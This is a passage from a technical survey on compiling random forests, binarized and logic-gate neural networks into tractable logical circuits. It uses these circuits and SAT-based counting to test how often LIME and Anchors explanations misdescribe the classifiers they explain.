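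A circuit for this vote is "WG, or FE and (W or G)". The trees are simple, but the circuit lacks the properties that make counting and reasoning easy. A student with all features positive satisfies both inputs of the top or-gate, so the gate isn't deterministic. Both inputs also contain W and G, so the circuit isn't or-decomposable.

Processing this circuit gate by gate gives the right reasons, because gaining a positive feature never changes a tree's vote on a student from yes to no. The method can fail on other forests. Suppose one tree votes yes for "X and Z", another for "Y and not Z", and a third always votes yes. The forest then computes Darwiche and Hirth's earlier example, "X and Z, or Y and not Z", for which the gate-by-gate method misses the sufficient reason XY.

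Solver encodings represent the majority vote using extra variables for a running count, so the resulting formula includes variables that are not features. Ji and Darwiche instead use a *sorting network*, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. Each comparison takes two values and outputs the larger and the smaller. For yes/no values, the larger is the "or" of the two and the smaller is the "and", so the network consists of ordinary logic gates.

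For the admissions forest, they would add a fourth input that is always false, because their network needs 2, 4, 8 or some other power of two:

1. Comparing W with G gives "W or G" and "WG". Comparing FE with "false" gives "FE" and "false".
2. The smaller of "W or G" and "FE" is "FE and (W or G)". The larger of "WG" and "false" is "WG".
3. Comparing these two results gives the second-largest vote, "WG, or FE and (W or G)". It is true if at least two trees vote to admit.

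With more than two classes, counting the votes for one class isn't enough to tell whether it wins. A class with four votes out of ten wins if two other classes get three each, but loses if another class gets five. Ji and Darwiche therefore compare classes in pairs. Class A has at least as many votes as class B if the number of trees that vote for A plus the number that don't vote for B is at least the total number of trees. A sorting network can check this condition.

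The circuits have size O(S + nk log² n) for each class, where n is the number of trees, k the number of classes and S the total size of the circuits for the trees. For forests of 1,000 trees with a maximum depth of four, the largest total was 3,837,629 nodes, and building it took 324 seconds. Even large forests therefore have encodings of manageable size, but these circuits don't make reasoning any easier. Even checking whether any instance gets a given class can take exponential time.

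### Making the forest tractable

An older approach merges the trees one by one into a decision diagram. The diagram has to store the full vote counts until all the trees are merged because, as *Large Random Forests* (2019) points out, storing only the majority decision at each step isn't enough. Suppose one group of five trees favours admitting a student and another group of five favours rejection. If the votes for and against admission are 3–2 and 0–5, the combined forest rejects the student by 3–7, but if they are 5–0 and 2–3, it admits the student by 7–3. The diagram may also contain impossible paths, such as one for people both under 18 and over 40, because the merging procedure treats the two comparisons as unrelated.

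Ji and Darwiche keep the sorting network but replace its gates with operations that combine whole decision graphs. While combining two graphs, they record which values of each feature are still possible and remove branches that contradict those values. This preserves the condition on repeated tests, so computing complete reasons takes linear time. They have no useful bound on the size of the graphs, and in experiments the sizes differed enormously. The table gives averages per class, again for trees with a maximum depth of four.

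| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes, compact circuit | Nodes, tractable graphs | Time for tractable graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xd6 | 9 | 100 | 2,318 | 43 | 2 s |
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 4 s |
| Shuttle | 9 | 50 | 9,987 | 29,637 | 126 s |
| Thyroid | 21 | 100 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 s |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 288 | 581,795 | 455 s |
| Wine | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 s |

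The number of trees does not reliably predict the size of the compiled classifier. The 100 trees for Iris all test the same four measurements, and most of their combinations merge. With more features, the trees can differ in more ways. If 25 trees have 16 leaves each, there are 16²⁵, or about 10³⁰, ways to choose one leaf from each tree. Most of these combinations are impossible or lead to the same decisions as others, but enough remained that the Wine forest needed over two million nodes per class.

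For some datasets, Ji and Darwiche used smaller forests here than in their comparison of compact circuits. On one of them, test accuracy was 90.6% with 15 trees and 89.2% with 10. That loss is minor, but the forests had to be small. On the datasets with 19 or more features, only the Thyroid forest had more than 25 trees.

Ji and Darwiche used the graphs to list all the sufficient and necessary reasons for up to 100 decisions per dataset. Ionosphere decisions had an average of 761 sufficient reasons, which took 77 seconds to list. On every dataset, changing fewer than two features was enough, on average, to overturn a decision. A solver could also find such a change, and because solvers can handle more trees, a solver is probably the better choice for someone who needs only one explanation from a large forest.

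Boosted ensembles add up their trees' numeric outputs instead of counting votes. If all the trees contribute equally, a boosted ensemble behaves like a forest, so compiling boosted trees is at least as hard as compiling a forest in the worst case.

### Compiling a network neuron by neuron

The simplest neural networks to compile have yes/no inputs and step activations, so each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is then a linear classifier. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a neuron outputs 1 if

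1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

The neuron outputs 1 if at least one of A and B is 1 when C is 0, or if both are 1 when C is 1. Compiling it gives the circuit "not C and (A or B), or C and A and B", which can replace the neuron and its weights.

The second stage connects the neurons' circuits in the same way that the neurons are connected. This gives a circuit for the whole network, but usually not a tractable one. Suppose a university admits students with exactly one of W and G. A network can compute this with one hidden neuron for "W or G", another for "not both", and an output neuron that requires both hidden neurons to be 1. The output neuron is an and-gate whose inputs both depend on W and G, so the circuit isn't decomposable.

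Shi and colleagues make the circuit tractable by turning each gate into an SDD, working from the inputs to the output. Combining two SDDs with s and t nodes takes time proportional to s × t, but the result can be larger than either, so a long series of combinations can take exponential time.

A rough bound for a network with 100 yes/no inputs and hidden-neuron weights of +1 or −1 shows how this growth depends on width, the number of neurons in a layer. An OBDD for one hidden neuron needs at most about 5,000 nodes, because after i inputs the neuron's running total can have only i + 1 values. A diagram for the whole network may need a separate node, after each input, for every combination of the neurons' running totals. With two hidden neurons, the bound is about 340,000 nodes, and with ten it is about 10²¹. Later layers don't raise the bound, because they depend only on the outputs of the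 first. A trained network may need far fewer nodes, but this isn't guaranteed.

### The digit study

In 2020, Shi and colleagues compiled networks that distinguish between two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. The first layer is a 7 × 7 grid of neurons, each of which takes a 3 × 3 patch of the image as input. Each second-layer neuron takes a 2 × 2 patch of that grid, and the final neuron takes the nine second-layer outputs. Shi and colleagues trained the networks with smooth activations and then replaced these with step functions.

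A network for telling 0 from 1 reached 98.74% accuracy. It was compiled into an SDD with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges that matches the network's output on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. The network's architecture makes it much easier to compile. It has only 59 neurons, none with more than nine inputs, and neighbouring patches overlap in a single row or column. The patches also never reach the last three rows and columns, so at most 169 of the 256 pixels can affect the decision.

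For one correctly classified 0, the shortest sufficient reason consisted of three white pixels. If those three are white, the network outputs 0 whatever the other 253 are, so it classifies at least one in eight of all possible images as 0. Shi and colleagues kept the three pixels white and drew a 1 with the others, and the network still labelled the image 0. The reason for a correctly classified 1 was longer, with three black patches at the sides and two white pixels in the centre, but they could still fill in the rest to resemble a 0 while the network labelled the image 1.

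The classifier's 98.74% accuracy on test images did not reveal this weakness. An attacker can use a sufficient reason to construct an error, because it lists everything the attacker must leave unchanged.

The SDD can also be used to study the whole network. Shi and colleagues found that, for most pixels, turning the pixel on could only push the decision in one direction. They also found a block of pixels near the middle that had no effect, because the decision never depended on the one second-layer neuron that received input from them.

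#### Similar accuracy, different robustness

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of feature changes that would overturn it. In the admissions classifier, robustness is 2 for the all-positive student and 1 for each of the other five admitted students. The average over all 16 students is 1.25.

A circuit can compute this average without going through the instances one by one. The computation starts with the formula for admission and keeps only the students who would still satisfy it after any single change, which leaves the all-positive student. Repeating the step leaves nobody. The number of students at each stage is the number with a robustness of at least 1, 2 and so on. The same procedure, applied to the formula for rejection, covers the rejected students.

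Shi and colleagues trained two networks to tell 1 from 2, using the same architecture but different random starting weights:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The networks differ by 1.25 percentage points in accuracy but by a factor of three in robustness averaged over all possible images. Nearly all of those images are noise, however, and the robustness gap is much smaller on real digits. The second network mislabels some test images after a single pixel is changed. A SAT solver could have computed the robustness figures for the test images, since each concerns a single decision. The average over all images requires counting, so it is the better argument for compiling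 the network.

### Weight precision

The neurons in the digit networks have few inputs, so they are easy to compile exactly. To test a large neuron, Shi and colleagues trained one with 256 inputs, one per pixel, to tell 0 from 1. The exact method can take time proportional to 2¹²⁸ at this size, so they rounded the weights and used the O(nW) method for whole-number weights. Each extra digit kept in the rounding makes W about ten times as large.

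Average accuracy over ten training runs was around 97.8% with one digit of precision, and it was 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five the compiler ran out of memory in all ten cases. There was little reason to use that much precision for this task. Results averaged over all 45 pairs of digit classes followed a similar pattern.

The single neuron with two-digit weights was almost as accurate at telling 0 from 1 as the network that reached 98.74%. The task is evidently easy, and one can explain a linear classifier's decisions without compiling it. The study shows that compilation works on a multilayer network, but only for a task that did not need one.

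### Thirteen features and thirteen neurons

Overlap between neurons can affect the size of the compiled circuit more than the number of inputs does. Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, compiled a binarized network that predicts whether house prices in a Californian neighbourhood are above average. It has 13 yes/no inputs and 13 hidden neurons, each of which reads every input. The circuit had 18,671 nodes, three times as many as the digit network's, although the inputs have only 8,192 possible combinations of values. It is only about a quarter smaller than a full tree with no merging, which would test all 13 inputs on every path and need about 24,600 gates.

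Once they had the circuit, Bertossi and León computed exact Shapley scores for 100 neighbourhoods in 4.2 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours when they applied the definition to the network's outputs. Preparing the circuit beforehand took 1.3 hours, nearly all of it spent writing the network as a CNF without extra variables. Extra variables would have distorted the scores, and removing them later could have made the circuit non-deterministic. The experiment is good evidence for the Shapley algorithm but weak evidence for compilation, because the network has only 8,192 possible inputs, so anyone could run it on all of them and build the full tree from the outputs.

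Yes/no inputs also discard information. Bertossi and León replaced each numeric feature, such as median income, with whether it was above average. The network then can't distinguish a value just above the average from one ten times the average. The paper doesn't report how much this reduced accuracy.

### What blocks ordinary networks

Most neural networks used in practice have numeric inputs, ReLU activations, thousands of neurons or more, and weights with many digits. Each of these properties causes a separate problem for compilation.

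Numeric inputs don't prevent a decision tree from being compiled, because the tree compares each feature with a finite list of thresholds. A neuron adds features together. Suppose it outputs "admit" when twice the exam score plus the grade average is at least 10. Whether a given exam score is enough then depends on the exact grade average, so no finite set of intervals for the two features reproduces the sloping boundary. Rounding the inputs makes the number of instances finite, but the circuit then describes the rounded classifier. Even with finite inputs, a digit image with 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey has 6,272 yes/no inputs, eight per pixel.

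A ReLU outputs a number rather than the single bit a step neuron outputs, so later layers in a ReLU network depend on how far each sum is above zero, and each new layer can add further boundaries. Depth is less of a problem in itself with step activations, though in image networks it widens the area each neuron depends on. In the digit networks, each first-layer neuron depends on 3 × 3 pixels and each second-layer neuron on 5 × 5.

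In a wider network, a diagram may have to track more totals, and more precise weights increase the number of values each total can have. If the weights have seven or eight digits, as is common, two branches almost never have exactly the same total, so the compiler has to detect equivalent branches in some other way. A solver can handle networks that can't be compiled because it represents the sums directly and searches for one counterexample.

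### No small circuit known, or none possible

A compiler can run out of memory even when the classifier has a small circuit. The compiler may test the features in a bad order, or an intermediate circuit may be far larger than the final one.

Hardness results concern whole families of classifiers. Audemard and colleagues prove that all nine of their questions are intractable for forests and multilayer networks by translating CNF formulas into these classifiers. One way to translate a formula with m clauses into a forest is to build one small tree per clause, which votes yes if the clause holds, and add m − 1 trees that always vote no. The majority vote is then yes only if every clause holds. The admissions classifier has five clauses, such as "W or F", so it would become a forest of nine trees. A network needs only one hidden neuron per clause and an output neuron that activates only when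 all the hidden neurons do.

Any fast method for finding instances that such a forest accepts would therefore solve SAT. Unless P = NP, no compiler can turn every forest or step network into a tractable circuit in polynomial time. Shi and colleagues add that deciding whether the robustness of one decision is at least k is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, and that computing the average robustness over the positive instances is PP-hard.

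Some classifiers provably have no small tractable circuit, however long the compiler runs. De Colnet's linear classifiers, which are step networks with a single neuron, need exponentially large DNNFs. Some forests also have no small DNNF. The linear classifiers have compact CNF encodings with extra variables, and each CNF can be turned into a forest that treats those variables as features. If the forest had a small DNNF, replacing every literal of the extra variables with "true" would give a small DNNF for the linear classifier, which is impossible.

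Classifiers trained on real data are unlikely to look like these constructions. For most such classifiers, nobody knows whether a small circuit exists.

### Counting in binarized networks without a circuit

A solver can use the random conditions described earlier to estimate counts without a compiled circuit. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) use this method to estimate how many inputs near a given one lead a binarized network to produce a different output.

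The main obstacle was the encoding, because a few hundred neurons written as CNF can produce millions of variables and clauses. Yang and colleagues instead built a solver that stores each neuron as one constraint, "y is true exactly when at least k of these inputs are true". For a neuron with five inputs and k = 3, if y is true and two inputs are false, the solver immediately sets the other three to true.

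The program also produces a certificate that a separate, formally verified checker can confirm. On a benchmark of 960 questions, Yang and colleagues obtained certified counts for 827, or 86%. The same approach with CNF produced certified counts for 41. Without certificates, their program solved 868, while the exact counter Ganak solved 424. Deciding whether any such input exists was much easier, and their solver did so for all 960 questions within 75 seconds each.

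The certificate covers the computation but doesn't guarantee that the random choices produced an accurate count. With the settings used, a count has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, which is accurate enough to tell a rare failure from a common one. If the true number were a million, that range would be about 556,000 to 1.8 million, and up to one run in five could fall outside it.

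### Models built to be encodable

One can avoid the difficulty of encoding a trained network by training a model that is already a formula. A *logic-gate network* consists entirely of gates with two inputs, such as "and", "or" and exclusive-or. There are 16 such gates. The admissions classifier would need five gates: "W and G", "W or G", "F and E", and two more to combine the results.

Ordinary training makes small changes to numbers, so it can't choose between gates directly. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual solution. During training, the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and each gate becomes a smooth function, so that "a and b" becomes a × b. Every node computes a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, and training adjusts the weights. At the end, each node keeps only the gate with the highest weight. The network can lose some accuracy at this step, because it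 was trained with mixtures rather than single gates. Researchers have trained such networks to classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes each gate as clauses and uses a SAT solver to check robustness and fairness for all inputs. A gate with two inputs needs at most four clauses, one for each combination of input values, so 100,000 gates need at most 400,000 clauses. The encoding is exact, with no rounding of weights. But any Boolean formula can be written with such gates, so compiling these networks is as hard in the worst case as compiling arbitrary formulas.

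Neural additive models restrict the structure in another way, by using a separate small network for each feature and adding up the outputs. Each feature therefore contributes to the score independently of the others. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) study how hard these models are to explain.

The greedy method for linear classifiers also finds a shortest sufficient reason here, once we know which value of each feature would weaken the current decision most. That value is easy to find because each network has only one input. If a network has one hidden layer of 64 ReLUs, its output is a line with at most 64 bends, and the lowest point must be at a bend or at an end of the input range. With 20 features, that means checking at most 1,320 values.

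No additive model, however, can represent the university that admits students with exactly one of W and G. One could add a term for the pair, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) considers additive models with interactions of any order. But the worst value of one feature then depends on the value of the other. If many pairs share features, finding the worst combination is NP-hard even for yes/no features.

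The table below compares the main types of classifier. The sizes come from the studies discussed in this and earlier sections, so other studies may report larger ones.

| Classifier | Whole encoding | Tractable circuit | Largest size reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian networks and linear classifiers | compact for linear classifiers | small for few features or small whole-number weights; exponential for some others | 30 features for general Bayesian networks; 256 for a linear classifier with rounded weights |
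| Decision tree | linear in the size of the tree | linear in the size of the tree | limited only by the tree |
| Random forest | close to linear | no useful bound; exponential for some forests | encoding: 1,000 trees, 3.8 million nodes; tractable: 25 trees, 2.6 million nodes per class |
| Boosted trees | one implication per leaf | at least as hard as for forests | encoding only: 50 trees per class |
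| Step or binarized network with yes/no inputs | one constraint or pair of inequalities per neuron | no useful bound; exponential for some networks | 256 pixels and 59 neurons, 5,900 nodes; 13 inputs and 13 hidden neurons, 18,671 nodes |
| Logic-gate network | at most four clauses per gate | as hard as for arbitrary formulas | encoding only |
| ReLU network with numeric inputs | linear constraints and a yes/no variable per neuron | generally impossible without rounding the inputs | encoding only |

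## How often local explanations misdescribe the classifier, and over which inputs to judge them

When a classifier has a compact encoding, a single solver call can check whether a local explanation has any exceptions. Ignatiev and colleagues ran this test for every distinct instance in five datasets, using the boosted ensembles of 50 small trees per class described earlier.

### Rules with at least one exception

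The test applies directly to Anchors, which returns a rule. LIME returns weights, so Ignatiev and colleagues made a rule from the current values of the features in its explanation. The sizes below are average numbers of features.

| Dataset | Instances | Features | Anchors: rules with an exception | LIME: rules with an exception | Anchors: size | Sufficient reason: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
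| Income (Adult) | 5,579 | 12 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 9 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest (Recidivism) | 3,696 | 15 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 778 | 11 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 21 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

A rule counts as wrong here if any instance contradicts it, so a rule that fails once in a billion cases counts the same as one that fails half the time. Anchors targets a precision of 95%, so some exceptions were expected. On the German credit data, no decision had a sufficient reason with fewer than three features. Anchors' rules averaged 2.2 features, so many were too short to hold without exception. The lending models were much easier to explain, since one or two features were usually enough to determine the decision.

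LIME had fewer exceptions than Anchors on four of the datasets, but the comparison favoured LIME. The user must set the number of features LIME uses, and Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the size of a sufficient reason they had already computed. On COMPAS, this was twice the length of Anchors' rules on average, and longer rules match fewer instances, so fewer could be exceptions. On the lending data, where the two methods used about the same number of features, Anchors did much better.

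On COMPAS, 20.6% of LIME's rules had no exceptions but contained features that could be dropped. The figure was 14.6% on the German credit data, and at most 1.7% for Anchors' rules on any dataset.

Ignatiev and colleagues also ran Anchors on the small animal classifier described earlier. To explain why a pit viper is classified as a reptile, Anchors returned a rule about hair, milk, fins and teeth. A toad in the same dataset matches the rule, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. The toad has neither a tail nor venom, so "amphibian" scores higher than "reptile". The classifier never tests hair or teeth, so the rule amounts to "no milk and no fins". When the rule holds, the classifier's five other yes/no tests have 32 possible combinations of results, and it predicts "reptile" for only three of them.

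A solver can also repair such a rule. Ignatiev and colleagues use the deletion algorithm but test the rule's own features last, which makes those features more likely to stay. For the pit viper, this gives the six-feature reason found earlier, which omits venom and keeps "no milk" and "no fins".

Checking and repairing rules took so little time on these models that, for ensembles of this size, there is little reason to give anyone an unchecked rule. LIME needed 0.28 to 0.64 seconds per explanation, and Anchors needed 0.10 to 0.39. Checking a rule took at most 0.17 seconds on four datasets and 1.33 seconds on the German credit data. Repairing one took under half a second on the same four datasets and 8.3 seconds on the German data, where finding a smallest reason took 63 seconds.

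### Counting the exceptions

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues counted how often rules fail for binarized networks trained on the income, lending and rearrest data. The networks had three hidden blocks, with about 25 neurons per layer. The largest encoding had 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses.

They combined formulas for the network, the rule and the inputs they wanted to consider. The rule's precision is the share of solutions in which the network returns the explained class. They estimated the number of these solutions and the total number of solutions by adding random conditions, as described earlier. For 300 instances per dataset, they compared the resulting precision with the precision that Anchors had reported, which averaged about 0.99.

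| Dataset | Average gap, all matching inputs | Average gap, inputs near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Rearrest | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the income data, the rules had an average precision of only about 0.65 when all matching inputs counted equally. This average is much more informative than the fact that most rules have an exception somewhere.

Anchors did better near the instance, but the study defined "near" loosely, including every input that matched the rule and differed from the instance in at most half of the remaining features. If ten features with four values each remain, three-quarters of these inputs differ in exactly five, because there are far more ways to change five features than one or two. The study therefore provides little evidence about inputs that differ from the instance in only one or two features.

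The counts are also approximate, guaranteed only to within a factor of 1.8, like the certified counts described earlier. That guarantee alone would be too imprecise to establish a gap of 0.13. Narodytska and colleagues rely on evidence that the errors are much smaller in practice, around 4% in an earlier study.

The likely reason for the gaps is that Anchors and the model counter measured precision over different inputs. Anchors used its own altered versions of the data, while the counter gave every combination of feature values the same weight. Too few samples can't be the main reason, because Anchors keeps sampling until a rule meets its target with enough statistical confidence. Narodytska and colleagues point out that sampling would also have worked well for their unrestricted counts.

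### Which inputs should count

A defender of Anchors can therefore reply that many of the counted inputs never occur, so nobody will ever need explanations for them. In the income data, for example, equal weighting gives an input describing a husband who has never married as much weight as one describing a married husband.

The admissions rule "admit if W and F" has a precision of 93% under the naive Bayes model's own probabilities, but only 75% if all students are equally likely. In both cases, the only exception is a first-time applicant with work experience who failed the exam and has poor grades (0.2552). The weighting affects how often the university expects to see this student, but not what the classifier decides. If the university tells an admitted student that work experience and a first application were enough, the rejected student can fairly object that they had both.

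The more realistic figure can also go out of date. If the share of applicants who belong to the "admit" class fell from 30% to 10%, the rule's precision would drop from 93% to 83%, even with the same rule and classifier. A sufficient reason such as WG would remain correct.

A method can also exclude impossible inputs without estimating how common the possible ones are. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) introduces CLIME, a tool that lets users describe the permitted inputs with a logical formula. CLIME samples inputs that satisfy the formula, with equal or nearly equal probabilities, and fits a linear model as LIME does. It needs a solver to handle the formula, but it only needs to query the classifier.

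Drawing inputs at random and discarding the forbidden ones is simpler but impractical when the permitted region is small. With 50 yes/no features, only 20,876 inputs differ from a given instance in at most three features, so finding one of them would take about 54 billion random draws on average.

Shrotri and colleagues tested CLIME on data about a bank's marketing calls, using a classifier that predicts whether a client will open a term deposit. If a client has never been contacted, the time since the last contact must be undefined and the outcome of that contact unknown. Ordinary sampling can produce a client who has never been contacted but agreed at the last contact. Other constraints required, for example, that students be unmarried and under 35.

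They averaged the results over ten random forests, with 100 explanations for each. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.90 without constraints and 0.89 with them, so excluding impossible clients barely affected it. When they also restricted the samples to clients who had never been contacted, fidelity rose to 0.98. Without constraints, the five most common features in the explanations included the number of earlier contacts, the time since the last one and its outcome, which are the same for all clients who had never been contacted. With the constraints, none of the three appeared.

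On the income data, fidelity was 0.68 for men without a college degree and 0.98 for those among them with no recorded capital gains or losses. A linear model can approximate a forest more easily over a narrower region, but the forest may also give almost everyone in that group the same prediction.

CLIME's method of estimating fidelity can also estimate a rule's precision. On 150 of the counting problems from the study of binarized networks, it was 7.5 times as fast as the model counter on average, with the same statistical guarantee. Someone who only wants a rule's precision therefore doesn't need to encode the classifier, even if some inputs are excluded.

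Constraints can help exact methods as well. Ignatiev and colleagues required each categorical feature to have exactly one value but didn't exclude unrealistic combinations of features, so some of the exceptions they found may be people who could never exist. The toad was a real record, but they don't report how many of the other exceptions were.

### Allowing a stated share of exceptions

If exceptions are acceptable, one can decide in advance how many to allow. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a set of the instance's feature values such that the classifier assigns the instance's class to at least a share T of all inputs with those values. Such a set is a sufficient reason when T = 1, and it can be shorter when T is lower.

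The deletion algorithm becomes less reliable when T is below 1, because fixing another feature can lower the precision. For the student who has work experience, is applying for the first time and passed the exam but has poor grades, "work experience" alone has a precision of 62.5% if all students are equally likely. Adding "poor grades" lowers it to 25%. Even if removing any one value from a set takes the precision below T, a smaller subset may still reach T, so finding a truly minimal set can require checking every subset.

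Izza and colleagues instead stop when no single value can be removed. In one of their examples, with a target of T = 0.7, this can return two features with a precision of 75%, although the third feature alone meets the target with exactly 70%. Such cases seem to be rare, at least for decision trees, where earlier experiments found that 99.8% of the sets obtained this way had no smaller subset that met the target.

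They estimate the precision by approximate counting or by sampling. For binarized networks, the explanations were one-third to two-thirds shorter than sufficient reasons. Users can choose between a long reason with no exceptions and a shorter one with a known rate of exceptions. But the definition gives every combination of feature values equal weight, so T = 0.95 doesn't mean the explanation is right for 95% of real applicants.

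### Rules that contradict each other

Comparing two rules can reveal an error without access to the classifier. If one rule predicts "admit", another predicts "reject", and a student matches both, at least one of the rules is wrong about that student.

Suppose the university uses Anchors with a precision target of 90% and the naive Bayes model's probabilities. One student could receive the rule "admit if W and F" (93% precision), and another the rule "reject if grades are poor" (99% precision). Both rules cover first-time applicants with work experience and poor grades. The classifier admits those applicants if they passed the exam and rejects them if they failed, so each rule is wrong about some of them.

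In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) looked for such conflicts in the three datasets from the original Anchors experiments. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, generated a rule for every instance in the validation set and used a SAT solver to find overlapping rules. The table gives the number of conflicting pairs as a share of all pairs of rules that predict different classes.

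| Model | Rearrest | Lending | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.31% | 2.47% | 4.03% |
| Random forest | 0.25% | 1.18% | 3.27% |
| Neural network | 0.52% | 1.07% | 3.61% |
| Logistic regression | 7.81% | 9.38% | 7.86% |

Every model had conflicts. The neural network for the income data had 597 different rules, with 3,212 conflicting pairs among them. The percentages are much lower than those in the boosted-tree study, but they measure something else. Two wrong rules conflict only if they overlap and predict different classes, and rules with many conditions rarely overlap. Some of the longest rules here had 17 conditions.

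Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate models get better Anchors explanations, because those models tended to have fewer conflicts. The lending results don't fit this pattern. Logistic regression had the second-highest test accuracy (83.5%) and the most conflicts, while the neural network had the lowest accuracy (82.5%) and the fewest conflicts. Logistic regression also had the fewest different rules on every dataset, so its rules may have been broader and more likely to overlap.

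Anchors produced the most contradictions for logistic regression, where it was least needed. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, and the greedy method described earlier finds a shortest sufficient reason for such a classifier in microseconds.

### Linear explanations of neural networks

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) tested local linear explanations on neural networks for 16 datasets, eight of them classification tasks. The classification networks had one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The networks had no encoding from which to compute the errors exactly, so all the errors are estimated from samples.

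Their explanations give weights to at most k features, and the weighted sum must equal the network's output for the explained instance, which LIME does not require.

Koriche and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. *Fidelity error* is the average squared difference between the linear model and the network across a neighbourhood, divided by four. *Relevance error* considers only neighbours that the linear model gives the same value as the explained instance. In classification, it is the share of these neighbours that the network puts in another class. Suppose an explanation for the all-positive student gives equal weights to F and E and zero weight to the other features. These neighbours are then the four students with both F and E. The classifier rejects one of them, so the relevance error is 25% if all students are equally likely. Equal weights on only W and G would give a relevance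 error of zero.

The two measures ranked the methods differently. With k = 5 and 5,000 samples, LIME had a lower fidelity error than their best method on 13 of the 16 datasets. On a speed-dating dataset, for example, LIME's error was 0.181 and their best method's was 0.203. But their methods consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME, and they attribute LIME's advantage in fidelity to the fact that its surrogate doesn't have to match the classifier's prediction on the input being explained. MAPLE, another local linear method, always used more than k features and often failed to match that prediction too. A surrogate can be closer to the classifier on average and still be a worse guide to inputs like the one it explains.

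Koriche and colleagues also prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error, where a higher σ means a tighter neighbourhood. For the settings above, with σ = 1, the multiplier is about 4.8, so a fidelity error of 0.203 guarantees only that the relevance error is at most about 0.97. With σ = 3, the multiplier falls to about 1.3, but each feature changes in only about 5% of the samples.

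Most samples in these neighbourhoods are unrealistic. The study splits each numeric feature into four intervals, with one yes/no variable for each, and flips every variable independently, with a 27% chance when σ = 1. Only about 40% of samples then place a given feature in exactly one interval. The Californian housing data has eight such features, so fewer than one sample in a thousand describes a possible house, or about three in 5,000. The comparison with LIME is fair because all methods received the same samples, but the errors mostly reflect how the networks respond to impossible inputs. Constraints like those in CLIME would remove this problem.

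### What one explanation can reveal

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much a person can learn about a classifier from a perfectly computed local explanation. They begin with the set of functions the classifier could be, given what the person already knows. Learning the prediction for one instance removes some functions from the set, and learning the explanation may remove more. They call the explanation informative if the second step makes the set less complex.

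Their measure is the Rademacher complexity. Draw n random inputs x₁, …, xₙ and give each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1. The complexity of a set of functions F is the average, over these random choices, of

the maximum over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions F is high if, for almost any way of labelling the inputs, F contains a function that fits those labels. An explanation is informative if random labels are harder to fit using only the functions in F that are consistent with it.

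Suppose we know only that a classifier is a decision tree over numeric features, with no limit on its depth. An Anchors rule is then informative only if it has no exceptions. A rule with 95% precision is not informative because, whatever labels we choose for n inputs that match it, a deep enough tree can give each input its own tiny leaf with the chosen label and adjust the rest of the region to keep the overall precision at 95%. A rule with 100% precision is informative however deep the tree is, because practically every matching input must get the explained class. If we know a limit on the tree's depth, a rule with exceptions becomes informative too.

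This argument applies only when features have a very large number of values. With four yes/no features, the rule "admit if W and F" matches four students. If we know that the classifier admits the all-positive student, there are eight possible sets of decisions for the other three. If we also learn that the rule's precision is exactly 75%, only three sets remain, because the classifier must reject exactly one of those three students. If the rule were instead a sufficient reason, the classifier would admit all four students, so only one set would remain.

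Shapley scores aren't informative for trees of unlimited depth either, and counterfactuals that merely give some instance in another class aren't informative. A counterfactual known to be the closest is informative, because every closer instance must get the original class. So the explanations that pass this test without further assumptions are those that describe a whole region without exceptions, such as the sufficient reasons that exact methods compute.

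Günther and colleagues conclude that users can't deduce anything tangible from current local explanations unless the developer also vouches for the classifier's simplicity or the explanation's stability. They doubt that such explanations are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation under the European Union's AI Act. This conclusion seems too strong for Anchors. A precision of 95% means that a random matching input has a 95% chance of getting the explained class, which could be very useful to someone who handles many cases, though it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular person. The positive results are weaker than they sound, because even a tiny reduction in complexity counts as informative.

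### Auditing and deception

An auditor may have to check explanations after the fact, without being able to query the classifier. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg that auditing local explanations in this way is hard. One obstacle is that any one explanation applies to few past decisions. If a rule covers 0.1% of applicants, a file of 10,000 decisions contains about ten matches. Even if the classifier gave all ten the explained class, the auditor could only be 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least 74%. The auditor can also look for rules that contradict each other, but finding none doesn't show that the rules are right.

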